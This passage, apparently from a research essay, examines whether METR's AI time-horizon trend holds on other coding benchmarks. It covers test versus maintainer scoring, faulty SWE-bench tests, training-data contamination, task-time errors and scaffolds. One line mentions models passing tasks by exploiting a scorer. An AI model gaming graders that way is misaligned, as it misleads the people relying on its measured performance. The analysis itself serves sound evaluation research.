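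This agreement is even less independent of METR than BRIDGE's. Liu and colleagues took human task times from METR, but Ho and colleagues took the models' time horizons themselves. If capability and log horizon both rise steadily, a line fitted between them will give roughly METR's growth rate for the models it was fitted on. The horizons on Epoch AI's web page *METR Time Horizons* are not an independent check either, because Epoch AI copies them directly from METR.

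The shape of the capability trend is more independent, because the capability scores use neither task lengths nor release dates. Capability still rose roughly linearly over time, which supports steady exponential growth in time horizons if the conversion holds. Ho and colleagues also found a possible acceleration in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This corresponds to the doubling time for horizons falling from 6.4 to 3.3 months, similar to the speed-up METR saw in 2024. The evidence for this acceleration is only suggestive, because their detection method also reported one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

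### A trend from machine learning tasks alone

A brief literature search found no time-horizon trend fitted to MLE-bench or RE-Bench alone. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses human times predicted by language models, comes closest. The MLE-bench results in BRIDGE could not support such a trend even with good human times, because 12 of the 13 models were released in 2025.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, argues that extending METR's measure to other benchmarks requires more of them to report human times. In machine learning, a single timed attempt can supply several of these times. People could work on a competition for eight hours and save their predictions after 30 minutes and after one, two, four and eight hours. Their average score at each point would set a separate threshold for models to reach, so each competition would cover four doublings of human time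 without IRT or a time scale taken from METR.

If three people each spent eight hours on each of 20 competitions, the total would be 480 hours, about a fifth of the time METR's baseliners spent on the original suite. Anyone replicating the trend would also have to run models from 2023 and 2024 alongside newer ones, with the same scaffold and time limit. Many of the older models would fail even the 30-minute thresholds, so the trend might have to start in 2024.

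## Passing the tests or doing the job: how scoring changes the horizon

Coding benchmarks usually count a task as solved when the model's code passes a set of tests. A project's maintainers apply a stricter standard, and a model's time horizon depends heavily on which standard a replicator uses. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests' standard and about 8 minutes by the maintainers'. Horizons may also grow more slowly under review, but this is much less certain. Mistakes in the tests, and answers that models saw in training, also bias the growth rate, though not all in the same direction.

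### Reviewing patches that passed

Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written in Epoch AI's runs, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests.

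The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They had no automated checks to run, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR made the review more lenient than usual by asking them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) shows why that matters. It surveyed developers on how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. METR concedes that its maintainers could still have guessed who wrote a patch, because AI code has recognisable patterns and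 the human fixes were already in their projects.

Reviewers also disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

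The adjustment assumes that reviewers would reject AI patches as often as they rejected equally good human ones. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, which gives some support for treating most of the rejections as noise. But the acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 55 to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

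After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the tests' scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap ranges from about 18 to 30 points as the 68% baseline varies across its confidence interval, so the maintainers' scores are lower throughout that interval. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

These scores count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. METR checked this assumption with the other 31 patches, which had failed the tests and covered 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution to only one of those issues.

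Besides rejecting patches for poor style, maintainers rejected some that passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were working but badly written patches. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

### The effect on level and on growth rate

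METR used the developers' time estimates to turn both sets of results into time horizons.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

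Every model has a shorter horizon when scored by maintainer review than by tests, and METR considers this the most robust result of the analysis. The exact ratios between the two horizons are much less reliable. They are calculated from rounded horizons, and two of the review-based horizons are extrapolations because they fall below 3.9 minutes, the time assigned to the shortest tasks.

METR does not mention the 68% adjustment in its description of these horizons. If METR did not apply it, part of the gap reflects inconsistent reviewing. With a slope of 0.6, adjusting Claude Sonnet 4.5's results would raise its horizon under review from 8 minutes to about 17, and the tests would overstate it by a factor of three instead of six.

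The gap in ability may also be smaller than the drop from 50 minutes to 8 implies. Most of that drop falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty on METR's suite. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of SWE-bench Verified.

A stricter standard can shorten every horizon without changing the doubling time. Suppose that maintainers accept 60% of the patches that pass the tests, whatever the model and the length of the task. A model then produces an acceptable patch half the time on tasks where it passes the tests 83% of the time, since 0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5. With a slope of 0.6, those tasks are 2.7 doublings shorter than the model's test-based horizon, so its horizon based on maintainer acceptance is shorter by a factor of 6.4. This factor is the same for every model, so the two trend lines are parallel.

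METR reports that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This gap is a poor guide to growth in horizons because the acceptance rate was also lower, averaging 57% of the test score. Together with the unadjusted difference of 15.5 points, the 9.6-point gap implies that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted acceptance rate by about 18. If the acceptance rate had stayed in proportion to the test score, it would have risen by about 16 points a year, so relative to its level it grew slightly faster than the test score.

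The 9.6-point difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, which leaves out GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores on Sphinx and pytest, but faster on scikit-learn.

The horizons point more strongly towards slower growth under maintainer review, but they are even less precise. A line fitted to the rounded values in the table gives a doubling time of about 4 months when tests score the work and 14 months when maintainers do. Without GPT-5, the maintainer figure falls to about 8 months. METR estimates that the doubling time is 9.8 months longer under maintainer review, with a confidence interval from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer, and warns against drawing conclusions from this estimate.

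The time horizon would grow more slowly under maintainer review if maintainers accepted a smaller share of test-passing patches on longer tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives a hint of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human fixes were more than 500 lines long, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. The model passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's reviewers examined 15 of its patches and found none mergeable.

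However, only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all patches that pass were acceptable, reviewers would reject all four about 6% of the time. All four also lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that the maintainers in the later study were told to overlook. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task, so a rejected patch can still save time.

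### What a maintainer's approval measures

The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot pass review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. One round of comments might recover much of the lost horizon. The study also tested only one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

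Joel Becker, one of its authors, argues in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that even a tenfold shortfall does not last long when capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, it would close in 10 to 20 months. That delay is short for a long-range forecast, but a tenfold error is still large for anyone deciding what to delegate to a model today.

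The gap may be a different size on METR's own suite. METR chose tasks that a program can score, and its paper acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that this tends to reduce the need for value judgments. Human reviewers might therefore find less to object to, but they might also find more, because many of the tasks are much longer than a typical SWE-bench fix.

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. Approval measures whether a patch meets a project's standards, which matters for usefulness, but it can't replace a test of whether the code works.

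*SWE-Gate* (2026) combines the two standards by turning requirements from maintainers' reviews into executable tests. Many repairs that passed the functional tests broke these additional requirements. A replicator can use such tests to score any number of models, including old ones, without paying for new reviews. This could produce a longer time series than the one based on five models and four maintainers.

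OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rough comparison from real work. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we take the geometric mean of each range and fit a logistic curve, the horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. That growth rate is close to METR's, but the horizon is far shorter than the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The tasks and models differ, and two dates are weak evidence of a trend, so this only suggests that how researchers define and score tasks affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate.

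### Tests that accept wrong code

Some patches pass the benchmark's tests without solving the problem. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can pass while breaking something that other tests cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and inspected a sample by hand. Altogether, they estimate that wrong patches inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

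*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with tougher tests. Of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, 19.8% failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

With the total-score method and a slope of 0.6, correcting for wrong patches that were accepted cuts the leading agent's horizon from about 97 minutes to 32. If the same share of accepted patches were wrong for a weaker model scoring 33%, its horizon would fall only from 5.6 minutes to 3.5. The correction is larger for the stronger model because this method stretches differences between high scores. The gap between the two models shrinks from 4.1 doublings to 3.2, which lengthens the doubling time by about 30%. Lenient tests can therefore make progress look too fast, at least when a replicator works from total scores.

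### Tests that reject correct code

Overly strict tests have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

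In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one mathematics task, the tests cover three issues that the human fix resolved, but the model is given only one of them.

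The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every solution a model could reasonably write, no score could exceed about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. In that case, leaving out the flawed tasks would raise the 80.9% to 97%, but would raise a score of 33% to only 39%. A percentage point near the top of the scale also adds more to the estimated horizon, so strict tests lower the latest models' horizons most and make growth look too slow.

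### Answers in the training data

A model that has seen the original fix can pass a test that no other solver could. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

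OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash Preview could do this from a task's identification number alone.

This shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores. Recalling a fix when questioned is different from using it during a normal attempt. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for a broader sign of memorisation. According to the summary of their results in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models recalled the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% on outside material.

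Exposure raises the measured horizon of any model that benefits from it, but it speeds up the trend only if newer models benefit more. They plausibly do, because copies and discussions of the benchmark have accumulated online since 2023. But the fixes themselves come from public repositories that older models may also have trained on. OpenAI questioned only recent models, so its audit can't show whether exposure has increased.

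### Why the net effect on the doubling time is unknown

The effects of strict tests and exposure are hard to separate because both affect the same tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% and, like GPT-5.2, solves 31 nearly impossible tasks, all of them among the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. A replicator could treat its results in three ways, each giving a different horizon under the total-score method.

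| Treatment of the flawed tasks | Score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the published score | 80% | 1.8 hours |
| Count the 31 suspicious successes as failures | 74% | 1.1 hours |
| Leave out all 82 tasks | 88% | 4.1 hours |

The last option is the fairest, because it removes tasks that measure luck or memory more than skill. But it assumes that exposure did not help on the other 418 tasks, which nobody has established. If it did, the 4.1-hour estimate is too long.

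The bias can also change over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed only about 20 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 flawed ones, which had held down earlier models' scores. The flawed tasks would therefore make a trend that ends in 2025 too slow, while a trend that runs through 2026 would include a burst of progress that comes partly from newer models passing those tasks.

To correct a doubling time, a replicator would need to know which flawed tasks every model in the trend passed and whether each model had seen the answers. Lenient tests further complicate the correction. The ceiling is less likely to have distorted the 70-day doubling time for 2024 than later estimates, because the models behind it were still well below the ceiling, but wrong patches and training exposure could also have affected it.

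Moving to a newer benchmark has not solved the problem. After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of exposure. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Investigator agents identified 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and human engineers identified 249.

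The faults again bias scores both up and down. Some tests were too strict and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked too little and accepted unfinished fixes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

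If all SWE-bench Pro tasks took people equally long and the slope were 0.6, the rise in scores would correspond to a horizon doubling time of a little under two months. Variation in task length would shorten this estimate. The horizon would be growing at least twice as fast as in METR's recent trend, but the audit does not report how often old and new models passed the faulty tasks, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from them.

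METR's suite has had the same kinds of faults. When METR revised it as TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or a model could easily pass them by exploiting the scorer.

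## Comparing doubling times and finding why suites disagree

Published doubling times for coding tasks range from 70 days to more than a year, but much of that spread comes from comparing different models over different periods. The table lists the main estimates, with the horizon of the strongest recent model in each series.

| Suite | Source of human times | Models | Released | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Horizon reached (minutes) |
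|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original | Mostly timed people | Frontier | 2019–2025 | 207 | 166–240 | 110 |
| METR, original | Mostly timed people | Six | Nov 2023–Dec 2024 | 155 | 92–493 | 39 |
| METR, TH1.1 | Timed people, 29% expert estimates | Frontier | 2023–2025 | 131 | 107–161 | 320 |
| METR, TH1.1 | Timed people, 29% expert estimates | Frontier | 2024–2025 | 89 | Not given here | 320 |
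| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' estimates | The same six | Nov 2023–Dec 2024 | 70 | 45–151 | 51 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 95 tasks, scored by tests | Developers' estimates | Five | Jun 2024–Sep 2025 | 130 | 82–305 | 50 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 95 tasks, scored by maintainers | Developers' estimates | The same five | Jun 2024–Sep 2025 | About 420 | 96 to no growth | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, total scores | Developers' estimates | Two | Feb–Nov 2025 | 158 | None | 115 |
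| LiveCodeBench and similar benchmarks | One researcher's estimates for LiveCodeBench | Claude 3 Haiku and later on LiveCodeBench | 2024–2025 | 60–180 | Not given | 50–200 |
| BRIDGE, pooled benchmarks | Inferred from model results | Best of each two months | Until late 2025 | About 180 | Not given | 120 |

The intervals for the sets of five and six models come from ordinary regressions on the published horizons. They leave out the uncertainty in each horizon, so the true intervals are wider.

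### Comparing like with like

For the same six models, time horizons doubled every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 155 days on METR's suite, a factor of 2.2. Using METR's 207-day doubling time instead gives a factor of about three, because that figure covers six years and growth was faster towards the end.

A raw comparison can even misidentify the suite with faster progress. The 158-day doubling time for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 also looks faster than 207 days, but the same two models give 115 days on METR's suite, so progress between them was slower on SWE-bench Verified.

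To be comparable, two doubling times must also describe the same quantity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's baseliners. On METR's own data, that horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. *Think Fast* (2026) uses existing benchmarks to measure what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, and finds doubling times of 246 to 387 days depending on the field. Neither result contradicts METR's trend, because neither measures METR's 50% horizon.

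Once the definitions match, a replicator can work through five checks in order:

1. Keep only the models that both suites tested.
2. If too few models overlap, cut both series to the same dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows what depends on this choice. It uses METR's rate since 2023 to set the growth of AI capability in an economic model, at 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. The rate since 2019 would have given 1.29.
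3. Apply one rule for choosing frontier models, and use the resulting list for both suites.
4. Put a confidence interval on the difference between the growth rates.
5. Compare the levels separately.

The rule for choosing frontier models matters because the suites rank models differently. Claude 3 Opus has a shorter horizon than the older GPT-4 1106 on both suites, so a rule that keeps only record-setters drops it. On SWE-bench Verified, it also drops the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which falls just short of GPT-4o. Choosing record-setters separately on each suite lengthens the doubling times to 174 days for METR's suite and 79 days for SWE-bench Verified. The ratio between them hardly changes here, but it easily could with so few models.

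For the fourth check, the better method is to take the ratio of each model's two horizons and fit a line to its logarithm against release date. Overlapping error bars are a poor guide. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that each model's interval is calculated independently, but an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the models' horizons together, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals imply. For the six models of 2023 and 2024, the fitted line shows the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubling 2.9 more times a year than METR's, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.1, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

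A difference in horizon length between suites needs less explanation than a difference in doubling time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits horizons to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats them as benchmark-specific summaries. They depend on who supplies the human times, what kind of tasks the benchmark contains and which attempts are available for each model.

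### A gap that changes direction

Comparing the same models on each suite also shows when the suites disagree. The middle two rows below use horizons based on test results for the 95 tasks that METR's maintainers reviewed, and the last row uses total scores.

| Models compared | SWE-bench Verified (days per doubling) | METR's original suite (days per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, November 2023 to December 2024 | 70 | 155 |
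| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2024 to February 2025 | 84 | 154 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, February to September 2025 | 315 | 193 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, February to November 2025 | 158 | 115 |

Until early 2025, horizons grew about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's suite. The SWE-bench horizons grew more slowly after that, once they had passed about 30 minutes, the time assigned to the benchmark's middle bucket.

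Comparisons between two models are rough, and three of the four rows share Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a single cause that always speeds up growth on SWE-bench Verified cannot produce this pattern, which suggests one distortion at the short end of the time scale and another near the benchmark's ceiling.

### Misjudged times for short tasks

If a suite underestimates how long its short tasks take people, weaker models' horizons come out too short and growth looks too fast. The ratio between that suite's horizons and another's then shifts steadily as models improve, as it did in 2024. Timing people on a random sample of tasks from each length range shows whether these errors are the cause.

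A partial check needs no new timings. Stretching the time scale raises the measured growth rate and lowers the slope β by the same factor. The product of the two therefore stays the same:

yearly gain in log-odds = 365 × β / doubling time in days

This product measures how fast the odds of success on a fixed task improve, and it doesn't depend on the human completion times assigned to the tasks. If two suites disagree on doubling times but agree on this product, the human times are the likely cause.

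For the six models of 2023 and 2024, METR's suite gives 365 × 0.6 / 155, or about 1.4 a year. These models' slopes on SWE-bench Verified aren't available, but using GPT-5's slope there, 0.46, would give 2.4. The gap falls from a factor of 2.2 to 1.7, so misjudged times seem to explain part of it. For the five models of 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI ran under standard conditions, the same calculation gives 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on METR's suite. These results are close, but the comparison relies on one model's slope, and the benchmark's ceiling may hide some growth.

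The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler does not rule out errors in human times as a cause of the disagreement. Its doubling times moved by less than 10%, even though the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, but the systematic error it tested was the same for every task. Such an error shifts the horizons without changing how fast they grow. The error on SWE-bench Verified appears to shrink with task length, from about eightfold on the shortest tasks to 10% on the long ones, so it could change the doubling time.

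Such an error would also affect METR's suite less because its tasks cover a wider range of lengths. METR points out that they span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings, so even an error that varies with length would not change the doubling time much. If METR's shortest tasks had the same error as the shortest SWE-bench tasks, and the error shrank steadily towards the longest tasks, growth over the whole range would look about 30% too fast. On SWE-bench Verified, the same error makes growth look two and a half times too fast because fewer than five doublings separate the short bucket from the 1–4 hour one.

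That protection applies to METR's long-run trend and is much weaker for a single year. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of its longer tasks lack measured times, so a systematic error in their estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days. If the true horizon for Opus 4.5 were half as long, the doubling time would be 193 days. The same correction would change the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 less, from about 150 days to 180.

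*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example from METR's own tasks of how much the source of task times can matter. Zhao used repeated runs to test whether a model's risk of failure, per minute of human work, rises or falls as a task goes on. With all TH1.1 tasks included, the results for nine of the ten strongest models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. With only the tasks that people had been timed completing, this was true for none of the ten. Zhao could not tell whether errors in the times or a different mix of tasks caused the change. A replicator can make the same split and compare doubling times between tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times.

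Random errors can speed up a measured trend too, even if they are right on average. Tasks recorded as very short include many that someone recorded too short by chance, and tasks recorded as very long include the opposite mistakes. This stretches the scale at both ends. If the errors and true times follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, Zhao's formula implies that growth looks too fast by a factor of

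1 + σ² / τ²

where σ is the typical size of the errors and τ is the spread of the true times, both in doublings.

In Zhao's worked example, where task times are widely spread, errors of 1.1 to 1.5 doublings stretch the measured distances by 6 to 11%. The times assigned to SWE-bench Verified have a spread of only 1.7 doublings. If random errors of 1.1 doublings make up part of that spread, growth looks about 80% too fast. Giving every task in a bucket the same midpoint distorts the result less, because the true times then scatter around the recorded one. Nobody has measured the random error in the developers' estimates, but having two groups of developers estimate the same tasks independently would show it.

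### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even correct human completion times can give a misleading growth rate if difficulty does not rise steadily with them. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) suggest two checks: whether human time predicts what models can solve (predictiveness), and whether a doubling of human time means the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale (comparability). METR's suite passes the predictiveness check overall, but difficulty for models is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes.

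One analysis replaced METR's straight line between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. This mainly changed the results for models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, moving some of those horizons outside METR's published 95% intervals.

The abilities estimated by Nguyen and Fithian's model, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), so their analysis did not overturn METR's plot. METR fits its straight line to tasks that take from seconds to many hours, so the flat stretch has limited influence on it. In effect, METR's horizons track general ability on the suite more closely than they track the human time at which success reaches 50%.

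SWE-bench Verified has far fewer tasks outside the flat stretch to constrain the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 or 30 minutes to 455 of its 500 tasks. Of the 5.4 doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 1106 and o1, 3.9 fell between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises as little over that range as it does on METR's suite, a modest gain in ability would move a model across the whole range, and the 70-day doubling time would overstate progress. This is an inference, because Nguyen and Fithian did not analyse SWE-bench Verified. The tasks in the 15–60 minute bucket also probably extend past the flat stretch.

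GPT-5's bucket scores fit the inference, with a slope of only about 0.35 below 30 minutes and 0.83 above.

Misjudged task times would produce the same pattern. Model results can't distinguish the two explanations, but timing people on the tasks can. If engineers with the right amount of context really finish the short tasks in about four minutes, difficulty is flat in that range. If they need closer to half an hour, as METR's small sample suggests, the assigned times are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's times are well measured, so the same doubt applies to the flat stretch on METR's suite.

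### Wrong slopes and saturation

A replicator who has only total scores must assume a slope, β, and a value that is too low makes growth look too fast. Recalculating the trend with several values of β shows how much the result depends on this assumption. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, changing β from 0.6 to GPT-5's 0.46 shortens the doubling time from 158 days to 128. A replicator who has scores by difficulty group can estimate β directly.

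The slope varies even between versions of METR's suite. Zhao's estimates, converted to the scale used here, exceed 0.69 for 15 of 32 models on the original suite but only one of 20 on TH1.1. The comparison is imperfect because the sets of models differ, but it is a reason not to treat a slope of 0.6 as a property of AI models in general.

The shape of the curve seems less important, at least on METR's data. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* reports that many non-logistic curves still produce an exponential trend, but they had language models do the refitting and checked the work only lightly.

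Saturation can distort the trend in either direction, depending on the method. On SWE-bench Verified, impossible tasks could account for most of the slowdown after February 2025. One can test this explanation by ending both series before scores pass about 85%, or by removing those tasks for every model.

On METR's suite, saturation shows up mainly as very wide intervals around the horizon estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the revised suite. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours is twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real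 or a statistical artefact. Refitting the trend without the newest model is a useful test of how much the growth rate depends on it.

### Differences in agent software

Scaffolds affect a growth rate only if they help newer models more or less than older ones. This shows up as a jump between submissions that disappears when the same models run in a common scaffold. For example, suppose GPT-4 1106's scaffold had halved its SWE-bench horizon and o1's scaffold had no effect. Correcting for this would reduce the growth between them from 5.4 doublings to 4.4 and lengthen the doubling time from 73 days to 90.

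This may explain some of the gap that remained in 2024 after allowing for the slope, because the official submissions used different scaffolds. Epoch AI's standardized runs brought the two suites much closer together, but they also covered later models. Running the original six models in the same scaffold would separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the dates.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, changed another 53 and moved to new evaluation software. Comparing the trends published before and after this revision can't show how much each change contributed to the faster trend. That would require running the old tasks in the new software and then swapping in the new tasks. The two published trends also aren't independent, because the public data releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs by Zhao's count.

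A common scaffold can still suit some models better than others. Running each model in both the common scaffold and its developer's own would show whether the trend depends on the choice of scaffold.

### Training aimed at checkable tasks

AI developers train models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to succeed at a task. This works best when a program can check the answer. METR observes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. A gradable benchmark will therefore overstate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers build for training, and such tasks are hard to make.

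Such training would speed up growth on all checkable suites, so comparing METR's suite with SWE-bench Verified or LiveCodeBench would not reveal it, because programs score all three. A widening gap between checkable tasks and work that people must judge would be a sign of it. In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter who worked with METR's codebase guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks and every seven months on more realistic ones.

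To test this, researchers can score the same work both ways across several generations of models. METR's study with maintainers is the closest attempt. Its estimated doubling times, about 130 days when scored by tests and 420 days when scored by review, differ in the predicted direction, but the interval around the review estimate includes no growth. About a dozen models released over the same 15 months would probably be enough to detect the difference the commenter predicted, if their results scattered as widely as those of the five models in the study.

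METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on judgment tasks but don't yet give a growth rate.

### What agreement between suites shows

Suppose that these corrections brought every coding suite to about the same doubling time. Researchers would still disagree about what that meant.

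On one reading, similar exponentials across suites corroborate METR's trend. The people who wrote the SWE-bench issues, estimated their times and built the tests were not the people who made METR's tasks, so an oddity in METR's tasks is unlikely to explain why horizons grow exponentially on both suites. The general capability index that Ho and colleagues built for Epoch AI, which uses no human times, also rose steadily. Disagreement about horizon levels weakens this reading only somewhat, because exponential growth soon makes up for even a tenfold error.

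Critics reply that the suites share the features most likely to make their results misleading. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Its tasks are automatically scored, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, seldom penalize a single mistake and take place in settings that don't change on their own. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" that distinguish real work from benchmark tasks, and Witkin stresses that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Most coding benchmarks share these features, so agreement among them would not answer the objection.

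METR partly agrees. It accepts that its tasks could introduce a selection bias because, like those in most benchmarks, they are mostly ones that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. This bias could affect growth rates as well as levels. If developers chose tasks spanning five doublings and models mastered them all in two years, the doubling time would be about 146 days. Another benchmark built the same way would tend to give a similar figure, even if progress was slower on work outside benchmarks.

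Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that an index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Witkin also objects that METR recruited baseliners largely through its staff's professional networks, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which could reward slow work (though METR also paid bonuses for speed). Replicating the trend on a suite timed by other people addresses these objections directly. The objections mostly concern the level of the time horizon rather than its growth rate, since hourly pay distorts growth only if it slows people more on some lengths of task than on others. Witkin's figure for messy tasks also concerns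 the level, and Kwa and colleagues found similar, though noisier, growth trends when they divided their tasks by messiness.

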